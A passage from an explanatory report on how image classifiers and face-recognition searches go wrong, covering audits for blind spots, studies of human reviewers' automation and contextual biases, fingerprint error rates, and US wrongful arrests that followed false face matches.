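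*Domino* introduces a framework that measures whether such methods find groups that are both coherent and underperforming, and its own method did better than earlier ones. It leaves the question of when people can act on the descriptions to future studies. Good results in the framework also don't show how many of the groups found in a working product would be real.

Some apparent blind spots will be flukes. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of photo, and its test set is divided into 100 groups of 20, about four groups will contain at least five errors by chance, an apparent error rate of 25% or more. Software that uses the errors to form the groups can produce even more false discoveries. Developers should therefore collect new images that fit a group's description and check whether the error rate is still high.

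*Fi-ImageNet-1k* provides a rare measurement of how often suspected gaps are real, though for single images rather than groups. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a listed class, most of them marked "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these images using image searches and descriptions from an AI model.

| Earlier verdict | Images | Confirmed outside the list | Actually on the list | Unresolved |
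|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed class | 474 | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| Total | 2,597 | 25% | 37% | 38% |

Even among images that earlier annotators had decided fit no listed class, fewer than half were confirmed as unknowns. Treating every suspect image as a missing class would have wasted much of a developer's effort, but ignoring the suspect images would have meant missing 655 real unknowns.

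### Coverage audits

A coverage audit can find gaps in training data before anyone trains a model. The method that Asudeh and colleagues developed, for example, lists combinations of attributes with too few examples. But some gaps harm accuracy much less than others, as the experiment with criminal records showed.

The training data of a large vision-language model is often too big or secret to audit this way, so outsiders have to test the model itself. Luo and colleagues compiled 560 concepts in seven categories, including cultural blind spots, recent changes, unusual viewpoints and objects with misleading text on them. They counted a concept as recognised if the similarity between an image and the concept's name exceeded the model's threshold.

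All 37 models tested recognised less than 80% of the full set of 30,752 images and less than 60% of a harder subset. Average recognition on the harder subset rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those from 2025. But between the 2024 and 2025 models, recognition declined in five of the seven categories. An overall average would not have shown these declines, just as overall accuracy did not show the missing cows.

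The harder subset may exaggerate the problem. It consists of images that an older CLIP model scored as least similar to their assigned names, and some of them may be mislabeled. A model can also fall short of the threshold while ranking the right name first. The audit is more useful for comparing categories than for estimating how often a model will fail in practice.

### Gaps that nobody has described

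Coverage audits can reveal gaps only in the attributes or concepts that someone has chosen, so nobody can use them to search for a gap they cannot describe.

The objection is weaker against searches for errors, because a reviewer can notice that a photo labelled "dog" shows a fox without having predicted that foxes would be a problem. The people who rechecked ImageNet had no list of missing classes to look for, yet the confirmed unknowns covered 522 different concepts.

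But a reviewer can find only what the image collection contains. If a farm supplies only daytime photos, reviewing them won't reveal the errors a classifier makes at night. Grouping software also depends on its embeddings. If those embeddings place foxes among dogs, the foxes may never form a separate group, and the software will have the same blind spot as the classifier.

Random checks of answers from the running system avoid both problems, but they find rare errors slowly. If a reviewer checks 300 random answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. The reviewer would need to check about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an error that affects one answer in 10,000. For gaps that rare, it is usually quicker to photograph the situation deliberately, but someone has to think of it first.

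## How well people judge the matches a machine proposes

When automatic checks let a wrong candidate through, the person who reviews the search has the next chance to catch the error. This is harder than it looks because the software has already discarded nearly everyone who looks unlike the probe, leaving the reviewer to compare the probe with the strangers who resemble it most.

People recognise friends easily, even in bad photographs, but with strangers' faces they are right only about 70% to 80% of the time on standard tests, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*. Those tests usually show two faces at a time, whereas a search may return dozens.

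### Candidate lists at a passport office

The Australian Passport Office searches its database for each applicant's face to check whether the person already has a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The office's software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight strangers it scored as most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick the matching face or say that there was none.

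In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit were right on 45% of lists for adults and 39% for children. The second experiment compared three groups, who had up to 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

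Someone who always answered "no match" would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraud. So the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often, but when the applicant was in the list, they wrongly answered "no match" about as often as everyone else.

Earlier tests with ten faces per list produced error rates of about 30%, but people chose the lookalikes for those tests from much smaller collections. The matching photographs were also taken on the same day, whereas the Australian photographs of adults were taken almost ten years apart on average, which makes a true match harder to see. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists with no match. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the software's ability to find close lookalikes among a million people.

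Longer candidate lists make a false match more likely. If a reviewer mistook one lookalike in ten for the probe, and the errors were independent, the chance of making that mistake at least once in a list of eight lookalikes would be 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

Participants were also slightly more accurate with applicants who were not White (52% against 48%), although people usually do worse with faces from ethnic groups other than their own. White and colleagues suggest that, because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are White, the software may have found closer lookalikes for White applicants.

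The software in this test is more than a decade old. A current algorithm would be more likely to rank the right person clearly above the others. But when the right person is not enrolled, better software may also return strangers who are easier to mistake for that person.

### Experience, training and natural ability

The passport officers had served for eight years on average and checked about 60 lists a day. Officers who had served longer were no more accurate. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had found the same when officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. Officers in that study accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

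A likely reason is that reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. An officer who approves a fraudulent application may never find out it was fraudulent, and so can make many decisions without being corrected.

Individual differences were much larger than the effect of experience. Among the passport staff in the 2015 test, scores ranged from 20% to 85%. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave the candidate-list test to seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability with faces. The super-recognisers scored 76%, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The gap between the super-recognisers and the examiners could easily be due to chance.

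Forensic facial examiners and super-recognisers express their judgments differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, asked both groups to rate pairs of faces from −3 (different people) to +3 (the same person). Examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. Super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers, so a detective may get less warning when one of them is unsure.

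The evidence for training is weaker than the evidence for selection. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports an experiment and also reviews earlier research, in which it describes the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. The examiners' good results don't show that training works, because people with a talent for faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. Few investigators have any training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a formal course.

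An employer can measure ability directly. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) adapted the candidate-list test to work out which passport staff should review the lists.

### When the software states an opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured it with 376 volunteers, later excluding 33 who failed a simple check with celebrity faces. The others judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the "different" label for the rest, so the labels contained no information.

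The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's skill at telling pairs apart from their readiness to say "same". If *H* is the share of true matches that a person calls "same", and *F* is the share of different people that they call "same", then:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means more skill. A lower *c*, the criterion, means the person needs less resemblance before saying "same".

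| Label shown | True matches called "same" | Different people called "same" | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels clearly changed the volunteers' criterion, the standard they set for calling two faces a match. Howard and colleagues found no reliable change in *d*′, which measures the ability to tell matches from non-matches, although the test could have missed a small one. The volunteers apparently saw the faces as well as before, so telling reviewers to look harder may not remove the bias. The average shift was modest, at 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. It was the same whether the labels supposedly came from a person or a computer, even though the volunteers were more likely to distrust other people than computers.

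People seem to rely more on an algorithm's label when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues report in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) that people followed the algorithm more when masks hid part of the face. Poor camera images could have a similar effect.

Police software often displays a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 untrained adults a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber on a scale from 1 to 7. The candidate with the top score received an average rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others.

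But the scores did not affect whom participants accused. About 74% picked one of the three men, splitting almost evenly among them. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first on the page, so position could explain some of the difference in similarity ratings. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people often choose someone from a list of strangers, but weak evidence that scores determine whom they choose.

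There is better evidence that an item's rank affects professionals. In a 2012 study, Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidate prints as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was correct.

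Favouring the top candidate is reasonable when the right person is in the database, but dangerous when they are not. A detective may also treat the reviewer's opinion as independent support for the software's ranking, even though the ranking influenced that opinion.

### When the reviewer knows about the case

Contextual bias arises when facts unrelated to the comparison influence it. In their second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as already in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Again, all three were the wrong person.

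Of the 84 participants who chose someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner, and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. Most participants were White, and this task used only Black faces, while the task with scores used only White faces. The experiment therefore cannot establish that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score.

Information about a suspect can sway professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their decisions after being told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

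If a reviewer lets a fact such as a criminal record influence the comparison of faces, someone else will probably count the same fact again. The record may be relevant, since a man with convictions for robbery may be more likely to have committed another, but it should count only once. Suppose the faces alone support a match with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the criminal record has a ratio of 3. If the odds were 1 to 100 before either piece of evidence, they become 30 to 100, a probability of 23%. If the reviewer includes the record in the judgment of the faces without saying so, and the detective then adds it again, the odds become 90 to 100, or 47%.

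*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) adds that forensic examiners usually learn about a case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. An examiner who accepts a weaker resemblance as a match when the case sounds strong puts innocent suspects at greater risk.

### When the answer is nearly always the same

The prevalence effect is the tendency to overlook something because it seldom occurs. In an experiment cited by Mueller and colleagues, people checking pairs of faces missed about 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

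Which error a reviewer is likely to make depends on which cases are rare. Most people who present a passport are its rightful holders, so a border officer may come to accept impostors. In a search for duplicate passports, true matches are rare, so the reviewer may come to overlook them. White and colleagues quote an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer checking 60 lists a day would see one about every seven working days, far less often than in their test. For police reviewers, the more likely error is unknown, because few forces can say how often the right person is in the gallery.

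Mueller and colleagues tested how rare mismatches and advice from software together affect people's judgments of faces. Their 160 pairs of faces included only 16 mismatches. A real algorithm judged all 160 correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. One group of 54 people saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

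The advice improved both groups by similar amounts, but nobody reached 100%. People who saw only the verdict became more willing to say "same" and so made more errors on the mismatches. Those who saw scores were more cautious when a score was close to the threshold. A score can therefore help if it is informative and the user knows the threshold. The scores of 98, 90 and 84 in the police simulation were random, and participants had no threshold to compare them with.

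Each of the three effects has its own remedy.

| Effect | Where the influence comes from | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The software's score, rank or verdict | Hiding that output until the reviewer has recorded a decision |
| Contextual bias | Facts about the case or the candidate | Keeping those facts from the person who compares the images |
| Prevalence effect | The usual mix of cases | Changing the mix, for example by adding test cases with known answers |

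None of these remedies makes it easier to tell a lookalike from the person being sought. The software still chooses the faces on the list, even when they are shuffled and shown without scores.

### Why two fingerprint studies disagree

Two studies of fingerprint examiners suggest very different risks from lookalike prints. *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) reports false identification rates of 15.9% and 28.1% on two pairs of prints. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.2%.

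Koehler and Liu used a compulsory test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. It included two close non-matches, meaning prints from different people with many common features and few differences. Examiners saw eight points that agreed, followed by one that did not. They made false identifications in 17 of 107 conclusions for the first pair and 27 of 96 for the second. The examiners' comments suggest that most who erred noticed no important difference. A smaller number noticed one and explained it away, as the FBI examiners did in the Mayfield case.

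Hicklin and colleagues took prints from searches of the FBI's database and asked 156 examiners to compare 100 pairs each, of which 20 were true matches. The examiners did not know this proportion, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The table gives the results for all 14,224 responses.

| Response | True matches | Prints from different people |
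|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not good enough to compare | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The studies' different rules account for part of the gap. The Chinese test discouraged "inconclusive" answers, as is the practice there, whereas examiners in the American study could decline to decide and did so for 30% of the prints from different people. Leaving out those responses raises the false identification rate only to 0.3%. But if the undecided examiners had been forced to choose, and a quarter of the "inconclusive" answers had become identifications, the rate would have been about 3%.

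The choice of prints probably matters more. Koehler and Liu deliberately used two very hard pairs, so their rates apply to such pairs. The American study averaged over 151 pairs from different people.

None of those 151 pairs seems to have been as misleading as the Chinese ones. About 75 examiners judged each pair in the American study, so a pair with the combined Chinese error rate of 21.7% would have misled about 16 of them. But no two examiners made the same false identification, and a single examiner made most of the errors. The low rate is therefore encouraging about ordinary search results, but it does not apply to a rare pair like the one in the Mayfield case.

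The difference greatly changes how strongly an identification supports a true match. With the American figures, the likelihood ratio is 62.6% divided by 0.2%, or about 300. If examiners recognised true matches just as often but falsely identified 21.7% of close non-matches, it would be about 3. An examiner cannot tell from the resemblance alone which ratio applies, because true matches and close non-matches both look very similar to the probe.

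Hicklin and colleagues suggest that the precautions some laboratories have adopted for searches of the FBI's larger database may be working. That is plausible, but the study did not compare laboratories with and without the precautions. Missed matches were far more common than false identifications, and different examiners repeated 15% of the wrongful exclusions. A second examiner may therefore be less likely to catch a missed match than a false identification.

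### Can a weaker judge improve a stronger machine?

On reasonably good photographs, current face recognition algorithms outperform most people. The algorithm in the Mueller experiment made no mistakes on 160 pairs, while 30 people in a pilot test averaged 64% correct. These results do not show how algorithms and people compare on blurred camera images.

People often fail to benefit fully from a machine that is more accurate than they are. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 untrained adults to judge 78 pairs of faces, each visible for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first decided alone, then saw a simulated system's verdict and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's.

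People corrected 1,513 wrong answers by following the system's correct advice, but changed 138 right answers to wrong ones by following its incorrect advice. Of the roughly 2,100 errors that remained, at least 1,300 were on pairs the system had judged correctly. People therefore made many more errors by not following correct advice than by following incorrect advice. If they had agreed with the system every time, they would have scored 92.3% but caught none of its mistakes.

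Unlike police reviewers, participants in the experiment could no longer see the faces when they received the system's advice. Hua and colleagues also created the system's errors by reversing its answer on a few pairs that were difficult for the real algorithm.

Software can instead combine judgments that the person and the machine make separately. If their errors are independent and each judgment gets the best weight, signal detection theory predicts:

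combined *d*′ = √(*d*′₁² + *d*′₂²)

The table applies this to a system that is right 92.3% of the time, assuming that true matches and mismatches are equally common and that neither judge favours one answer.

| Accuracy of the person alone | Best combination | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

A typical participant in the Hua experiment could have added less than one percentage point to the system's accuracy, and weighting that person's judgment equally with the system's would have made the result worse. A skilled examiner could add much more. This is consistent with a 2018 study in which Phillips and colleagues compared forensic examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms. Howard and colleagues cite it as evidence that the best algorithms rivalled trained examiners and that combining independent judgments improved accuracy.

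The gain shrinks if the reviewer and the system make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer who is 90% accurate would raise the system's accuracy to 94.2% instead of 97.2%. Mueller and colleagues asked another 111 people to rate the similarity of the faces, and the average ratings correlated with the algorithm's scores at 0.54 for true matches. The correlation for mismatches was 0.43, but this could be chance because there were only 16 pairs.

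Reviewers may miss even software errors that would otherwise be obvious to them, such as a match between a man and a woman. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people assisted by an algorithm did no better when its errors fell on pairs that humans found easy to judge than when they fell on hard ones.

A person can also contribute facts the algorithm lacks, such as a tattoo visible in only one image, the height of a doorway, or proof that the candidate was elsewhere. A reviewer who is poor at matching faces can still use an alibi to rule someone out. But people do not always use such facts well. In the simulation by Stewart and Kukucka, 22 of the 84 people who accused someone chose the man who was in prison when the robbery happened. The researchers suspect that many of them noticed he had been in prison but not when.

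## How wrong matches led to arrests and an armed police response

Wrong face matches, harmless in experiments, have led police in the United States to arrest innocent people. Court filings and news reports trace three recent cases from the original picture to the discovery of the mistake. Many details about what officers knew or failed to check come from lawsuits and remain allegations.

### Robert Dillon

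Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. The following August, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. The State Attorney's Office named his case as one of two in which face recognition helped lead the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to the wrong suspect, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*.

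The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing the police on Dillon's behalf. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), an officer used his phone to take two pictures of the suspect. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer was photographing a computer screen that showed the restaurant's security footage. They say the image was low-resolution and the face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

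The lead investigator sent pictures of the suspect to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face search had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the suspect. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not say how many other people the search had returned or what their scores were.

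The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and, by his account, mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January, the restaurant's manager picked him out of six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But she had also told police the suspect was a regular customer, which was unlikely for a man from Fort Myers. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

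According to the complaint, the investigator skipped several checks. He never asked McDonald's for its order or payment records, although the suspect seems to have ordered through an app. He didn't look for the regular customer in older footage, and nobody showed the girl any photographs. After six months with no recorded work on the case, he applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. The complaint says the application left out Dillon's denial, where he lived, the plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer.

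Jacksonville Beach police have said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, has said that a face match alone is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. He said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for bringing him only a face match.

Nobody has publicly shown whether the real offender was in the gallery, and it is uncertain which gallery the sergeant searched. The original complaint says he used FACES, a Florida system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photographs. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes FACES only as one of the systems available to the sheriff's office. If the sergeant did use FACES, the offender would probably have been in the gallery if he was a local man with a Florida licence. In that case, the poor probe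 image may have scored higher against Dillon's photograph than against the offender's own, and the error would not have come from a missing reference image.

### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85% match". The buyer and his brother, who had also met the seller, each picked Richardson out of a photo lineup in separate sessions, and a judge signed an arrest warrant.

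Richardson learned of the warrant when he called police to his home about an unrelated disturbance, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. He spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced time cards showing he was at work nearly 400 miles away at the time of the sale. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

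The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor. Its statement in Action News Jax's *JSO* (the office's initials) says that two judges found probable cause, the second after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. The office also notes that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller. The case against Richardson seemed to include a face match and three identifications by two people, but his resemblance to the seller could explain all of them.

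Whether the seller was in the gallery is unknown. Which images served as probes is also slightly uncertain. Action News Jax reports that an investigator used the software on both the video and a fake Georgia identity card the seller had given the buyer, but the sheriff's office mentions only the video.

### Why a lineup does not confirm a face search

A photo lineup places the suspect among fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent and looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, a mistaken witness has no more reason to choose him than to choose a filler. In a lineup of six, a witness who guesses would pick him one time in six.

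The ACLU argues that a face search removes this protection. The software selects the suspect from a large gallery because he resembles the offender, and the police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect. The suspect is therefore likely to look more like the offender than anyone else in the lineup, even if he is innocent. A witness who picks him may be responding to the same resemblance that the software found, so the police may be counting the same evidence twice.

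In an invented example, there is a 20% chance after the face search that the candidate is the offender, and a witness would pick the real offender from a lineup 60% of the time. The value of the witness's choice as evidence then depends on how often the witness would pick the candidate if he were innocent. The last column assumes that a second witness chooses independently.

| Innocent suspect | Chance a witness picks him | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after one witness | After two witnesses |
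|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more like the offender than the fillers | 5% | 12 | 75% | 97% |
| Lookalike found by a face search | 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 36% |

Two witnesses would make a strong case against an ordinary suspect, but a lookalike identified by two witnesses is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A judge who reads only that two people identified the suspect cannot tell whether he is a lookalike.

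The ACLU goes slightly too far when it says that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match, because the lineup is still a test, though a much weaker one than it appears. People and software judge resemblance differently, and a poor probe may return someone who looks quite unlike the offender to a person who met him. A witness with a good memory could then reject the whole lineup, which would be useful evidence in the suspect's favour.

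As evidence, the ACLU notes that a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it had counted by June 2026. These cases show that witnesses make this error, but not how often. When a witness rejects an innocent candidate, the police may never arrest him, and then the case would not be on the list. A realistic replacement for the 40% in the table would have to come from experiments with lineups built around lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) is about such lineups.

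### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. On 14 July, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who says she had never been to North Dakota. She was held for 163 days, until prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December because her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations from an unrelated matter, so the false match may not account for all her time in custody there.

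Early reports, including Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, said the software had matched Lipps to surveillance video. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, corrected this in March 2026. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also included the surveillance pictures.

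Zibolski noted that the photograph on a fake card does not have to show the person using it. If the thief had put a picture of Lipps on the card, perhaps taken from social media, the software may have identified the face correctly. The mistake would then have been assuming that the face was the thief's, which a better algorithm would not have prevented. If the card showed the thief or a third person, Lipps was a lookalike. Nobody has publicly established whose photograph was on the card, or whether the thief was in the gallery.

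A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). That check could have caught the error no matter who was pictured on the card. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that she and the woman in the video differed in face, build and tattoos.

Other evidence might have cleared her sooner. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told A&E that the police had fingerprints and DNA from the thief. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that the lawsuit claims a West Fargo investigator considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. West Fargo police say they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone over the theft in their city.

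Fargo has admitted errors but denies breaking the law. In its reply to the lawsuit, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city says its investigators used other methods alongside face recognition. It concedes that the department had no written policy on the technology and no in-house training in it. In December 2026, the city asked a federal judge to dismiss the $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

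### A snack bag at Kenwood High School

Object recognition errors can also send armed police after an innocent person. On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of Doritos. The software, made by Omnilert, monitored the school's security cameras.

Omnilert said that its staff reviewed the alert, thought the image showed a gun and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who reportedly had not realised it was cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. The student said officers arrived with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

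The district's reviewers had corrected the software's mistake before the police arrived, but their cancellation of the alert did not stop the response. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, which is true only of the steps up to the cancellation. It is unclear whether a training gap caused the original error. The software's training data may have included too few pictures of people holding snack bags, or the bag may have looked like a gun from that angle, as it did to Omnilert's reviewer.

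### How many wrongful arrests are known

The ACLU's count of wrongful arrests in the United States had risen from at least 15 to at least 16 by September 2026, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but the press did not report the role of face recognition until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 did not become public until April 2026.

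Some cases may never come to light. Wessler says that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, so a defendant may not learn that a face search took place. The known cases also over-represent people with good alibis. Richardson had time cards and Lipps had bank records, but an innocent person who was at home alone, a mile from the crime, might have no evidence to show a prosecutor.

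Other cases are difficult to classify. Police in Minnesota held 19-year-old Kylese Perryman for five days over a carjacking and robberies in 2021. It is unclear whether face recognition software or a detective comparing photographs first picked him out, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023). The county gave conflicting accounts, at one point saying that the images had not been clear enough for the software.

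The count is also not an error rate. FACES alone handled more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the original Dillon complaint, or about 96,000 a year. Most searches do not lead to an arrest, so comparing 16 arrests over several years with the number of searches makes wrongful arrests seem very rare. The share of arrests following a face match that turned out to be wrong would be more useful, but no national figure appears to exist.

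### What police say they gain

Police accounts of success have a similar weakness. The New York Police Department says that in 2019 it received 9,850 requests for face searches and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. About a quarter of the requests produced a lead, which could be very valuable when there was no other suspect. But a possible match may be the wrong person, and the figures do not show how many matches were correct or how many of the crimes detectives would have solved anyway.

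The department also said it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a face match. The ACLU's list now includes Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025.

Live face recognition has a better record in the Western Australian trial, where police say no wrong alert led to an arrest. An officer responding to a live alert can ask the person for identification before deciding what to do. Detectives working from recorded footage have to look for other evidence, such as the time cards that cleared Richardson, and can do so before asking for a warrant.

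## Designing human review for high-stakes identification

Human checks did not prevent the arrests of Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps. How effective a check is depends on choices an organisation makes in advance, such as which images it will search with, what its reviewers know and what must happen before anyone acts on a match. Each precaution has a drawback, usually more missed matches or more staff time.

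### Whether to search at all

A very poor search image can score higher against a photo of a stranger than against another photo of the same person, so someone should judge the image before searching with it. In St. Louis, police used a blurry, distant picture of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The system still returned candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, who spent about 17 months in jail. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that the manual had warned users that the system needed high-quality images.

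UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition* reports that HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that officers there had also uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has told forces to set and use image quality standards.

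Some suppliers have encouraged police to repair poor images. *Facial Recognition*, a guide for police from the American company Vigilant Solutions, recommends pasting open eyes onto a probe image if the person's eyes are closed. It says this has returned candidates "hundreds – if not thousands – of times", but that does not show how many were the right person. The pasted eyes also affect the embedding, so the software is partly searching for someone else's face.

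A strict quality standard will block some searches that would have found the offender. A police force could allow exceptions for serious crimes, provided every later document describes the image as substandard and lists any edits. Someone other than the detective seeking the lead should decide whether to grant an exception.

### How many candidates to show

When a probe is low-resolution, the mate may be far down the candidate list, so the Vigilant guide advises analysts to ask for 200 to 500 candidates. But a longer list also contains more strangers whom the analyst could mistake for the mate.

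Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, and the errors are independent. In a mate-absent search, the chance of at least one false match is 0.8% with eight candidates, 18% with 200 and 39% with 500. The real increase would probably be smaller, since candidates further down the list usually look less like the probe.

With good probe images, a short candidate list rarely leaves out a match that a longer list would include. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind Britain's Police National Database, it ranked the right person first in nearly every search where that person was in the database. Long lists help mainly with poor probes, which reviewers also find hardest to judge. A force should at least fix the list's length before the search, because a detective who keeps extending it until someone looks plausible will usually find a candidate, even if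 the right person isn't in the database.

### What the reviewer sees

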